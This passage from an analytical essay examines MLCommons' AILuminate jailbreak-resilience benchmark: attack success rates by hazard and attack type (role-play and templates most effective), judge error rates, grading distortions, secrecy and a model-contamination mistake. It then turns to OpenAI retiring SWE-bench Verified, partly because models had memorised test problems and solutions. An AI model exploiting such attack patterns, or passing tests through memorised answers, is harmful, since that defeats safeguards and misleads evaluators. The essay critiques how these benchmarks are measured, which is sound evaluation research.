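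| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

MLCommons explains the pattern by noting that models almost always refuse plain requests about violent crime, so an attack has more refusals to overcome there. However, the plain-request figures come from few responses. Each category has 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three responses. For sexual content, the standard error on the plain-request rate is about three percentage points, so the negative gap could easily be due to chance.

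Rates of unsafe responses varied more by type of attack than by type of hazard. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and structured wrappers 32.8%, while four other categories of attack ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. MLCommons suggests that some of the low rates may come from models failing to understand the altered request rather than refusing it.

### Why the gap fell from 19.8 to 7.57 points

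A year earlier, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reported a gap of 19.81 points for version 0.5 of the same benchmark. MLCommons warns against concluding from the two gaps that models became more than twice as resistant, because it changed nearly everything between the two releases.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Requests | 1,200 | 264 |
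| Attacks | Undisclosed | A different undisclosed set |
| Judge | One model with written instructions | Several models in stages |
| Unsafe, plain requests | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe, under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.81 points | 7.57 points |

The choice of models alone could account for much of the fall. In version 1.0, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier figure. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged about zero. MLCommons had aimed for five models of each size, but two dropped out when the hosting company changed its service. If both were small models with a gap of 21 points, including them would have raised the overall average to about 10.

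Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. None of the 39 models in version 0.5 had done so. These three may have learned to recognise attacks and refuse them. Alternatively, they may have failed to follow the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to decode their responses. Only the first would be an improvement in safety, and MLCommons acknowledges that it cannot tell from its results which explanation applies.

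The mix of attacks also affects the gap. Goel and colleagues noted that their score gave every attack equal weight, so weak attacks diluted the effect of strong ones. A new release with more weak attacks would show a smaller gap for the same models.

The remedy is to run the old and new versions on some of the same models, as Recht and colleagues did with image classifiers. MLCommons could do this privately, but outsiders cannot, because the models in version 0.5 are anonymous and both sets of attacks are secret. Renewing a suite therefore makes results less comparable over time unless the maintainers test some models on both versions, and when the material is secret, only they can do so.

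### Error rates that cannot hold for the whole benchmark

For version 0.5, the judge missed 17.1% of unsafe responses in validation and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Goel and colleagues considered this too inaccurate for a version 1.0. The judge in version 1.0 missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so on the second count it did worse. (MLCommons measured the two judges on different responses, which makes this comparison rough too.)

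Under the usual formula for judge error, a true unsafe rate of α would give an expected measured rate of

$$0.836\,\alpha+0.379\,(1-\alpha)=0.379+0.457\,\alpha.$$

Even a perfectly safe model would be expected to score 37.9%. Yet the benchmark measured 11.08% on plain requests, 18.65% under attack, and 35.7% for the most successful category of attacks. Putting the overall rate under attack into the formula gives α = −42%, which is impossible. The validation error rates therefore cannot describe the benchmark's responses as a whole.

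The mix of responses is the most likely explanation. The judge first checks for a refusal, and plain refusals are easy to recognise. If 80% of safe responses in the full benchmark were refusals that the judge never flagged, and it flagged 37.9% of the rest, its overall false alarm rate would be 7.6%. The validation set presumably had a larger share of difficult responses, much like the selected sample in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. MLCommons does not give a breakdown that would show whether this is right, so readers know that the judge is often wrong on some kinds of response but not how often it was wrong in the benchmark results.

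The human labels also have weaknesses. The validation set has 859 responses, produced from 15 requests, and omits two of the attacks. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88). A single reviewer then labelled the other 819.

For the Resilience Gap, the judge's most important property is whether it errs equally often with and without attacks. MLCommons reports one pair of error rates and notes that attacked responses are harder to judge than ordinary ones. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 10% with and without attack, and the judge recognises 90% of unsafe responses in both conditions. If it flags 2% of safe responses to plain requests and 10% of safe responses under attack, the measured unsafe rates are 10.8% and 18.0%. The measured gap would be 7.2 points, nearly the benchmark's average, although the attacks did not change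 the model's true unsafe rate.

This invented case shows what the published figures allow, and the attacks surely caused some of the increase in unsafe responses. But the results fit the case well in one respect. Unsafe rates ranged across hazards from 1.56% to 20.31% on plain requests, but only from 14.78% to 22.66% under attack. MLCommons argues that attacks that strip away refusals would bring the categories closer together, but a judge that raised a similar number of false alarms in every category would have the same effect.

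### Whether relative grades survive the error

MLCommons accepts that the absolute rates are imprecise but maintains that the judge is stable enough for relative grades. It grades a model by dividing the model's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model, which is meant to cancel errors that affect all models alike. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor".

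Dividing each model's unsafe rate by a reference model's cancels out the unsafe responses a judge misses, but not its false alarms. If a judge recognises 80% of unsafe responses and never flags a safe one, every model's rate shrinks by a fifth and the ratios stay the same. False alarms add a similar amount to every model's rate, which pushes the ratios towards 1. For example, if a reference model has a true unsafe rate of 5% and another model has a rate of 20%, the true ratio is 4, which is graded "Poor". A judge that recognises 90% of unsafe responses and flags 10% of safe ones would measure rates of 14% and 26%. The ratio would then be 1.86, which raises the worse model's grade to "Fair".

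With the validation error rates, the same two models would score about 40% and 47%, and both would be graded "Good". No model could expect a "Poor" grade, because the highest possible ratio would be 83.6/37.9, or about 2.2. False alarms also prevent models from earning the top grade, "Excellent", which requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. A model that gave only safe responses would miss it if the judge flagged more than one in 1,000 of them.

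The ranking of the models is more reliable than their grades. If the judge has the same error rates on every model and recognises unsafe responses better than chance, a model with a higher true rate has a higher expected score. MLCommons concedes that the error may vary with the model, the attack and the hazard, so even the ranking could be wrong. Its claim is therefore reasonable for large differences between models but doubtful for the grade boundaries.

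### What secrecy protects and what it costs

MLCommons withholds the names of the attacks, the finished prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It does this to avoid handing out working attacks, especially against open models that nobody can patch centrally, and to stop developers from training on the test or tuning their models to the judge. Withholding the material can enforce restrictions that HarmBench and JailbreakBench rely on their users to follow voluntarily.

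So far the protection is partial. Goel and colleagues had expected version 1.0 to use hidden requests, but all 264 requests come from the public practice set, and the attacks are mostly variations on known techniques. A developer could combine the public requests with known attacks and train on something very similar to the real test. Secrecy also restricts which models MLCommons can include. It left out closed commercial systems, including many of the most widely used, partly because it could not control what their owners did with the prompts.

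A mistake in version 1.0 shows how hiding test material makes outside checking harder. MLCommons meant to exclude any model it had used to prepare attacks, since an attack optimised on a model is likely to work unusually well against it. After running the benchmark, it found that one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the eight models under test, to generate its prompts. MLCommons had also used this model to help choose the most effective settings for the attacks in general.

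MLCommons kept both the model and the attack, and warned that Qwen's gap may be too large. It calculated the most that removing the attack could change. If *R* is Qwen's unsafe rate over all 11 attacks and *r* its rate on the affected one, removing that attack lowers the average by

$$R-\frac{11R-r}{10}=\frac{r-R}{10}\le\frac{1-R}{10}.$$

If *R* were 40%, the rate could fall by at most six points, and MLCommons states that Qwen's grade would not change. This limit covers only that one attack, not any advantage the others gained when MLCommons chose their settings partly on Qwen. Qwen is one of only three small models, which account for nearly all of the benchmark's average gap, so a bias in its score also biases the headline figure.

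MLCommons deserves credit for reporting the overlap, though it could have recalculated Qwen's score without the attack instead of giving a limit. Readers could not have found the problem themselves because they don't know which attacks MLCommons used or which models helped to write them. Zhang and colleagues could test openly for a milder form of this bias. When they removed the Llama models from development, the ASR of a larger Llama model fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%.

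MLCommons keeps its full records and offers controlled access to authorised auditors and researchers. By the time of publication, one member organisation had reviewed the attack code under this arrangement. The teams that found faults in HarmBench's judge needed no permission, and they used different data and different definitions of harm. A few approved auditors are unlikely to provide the same variety. As a compromise, MLCommons could release each judge once a new one replaces it. An old judge contains no attack prompts, so releasing it would probably create little risk of misuse, and outsiders could then measure how much its errors had affected earlier results.

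When version 1.0 appeared, version 1.1 was still a plan. MLCommons intends to use hidden requests, a larger and better-checked set of human labels, a new judge, more attacks and a broader choice of models. These changes would address most of the faults above, but would also make the next Resilience Gap hard to compare with 7.57 unless both versions test some of the same models.

### Retiring a suite

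Some suites cannot be repaired. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a well-known set of 500 programming problems that it had helped to create. Models' scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the test.

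Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the full set). Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that was not given in the problem. If no model could solve the faulty problems honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

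Models could get past that ceiling if they had seen the answers. One OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. When OpenAI probed recent models from three developers, all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. A higher score might therefore reflect more exposure to the test. OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting these scores too.

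OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because the suite ranked its models, but it published examples of the faulty checks and memorised solutions, so others could examine its case. It recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro, and has since audited that too. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A prominent developer can speed up a suite's retirement by refusing to report scores on it. No prominent developer has made a comparable decision about AdvBench in jailbreak research. Chanin advises retiring SCR and TPP, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers could do so with little work because they can rescore SAEBench's public collection of SAEs on any replacement.
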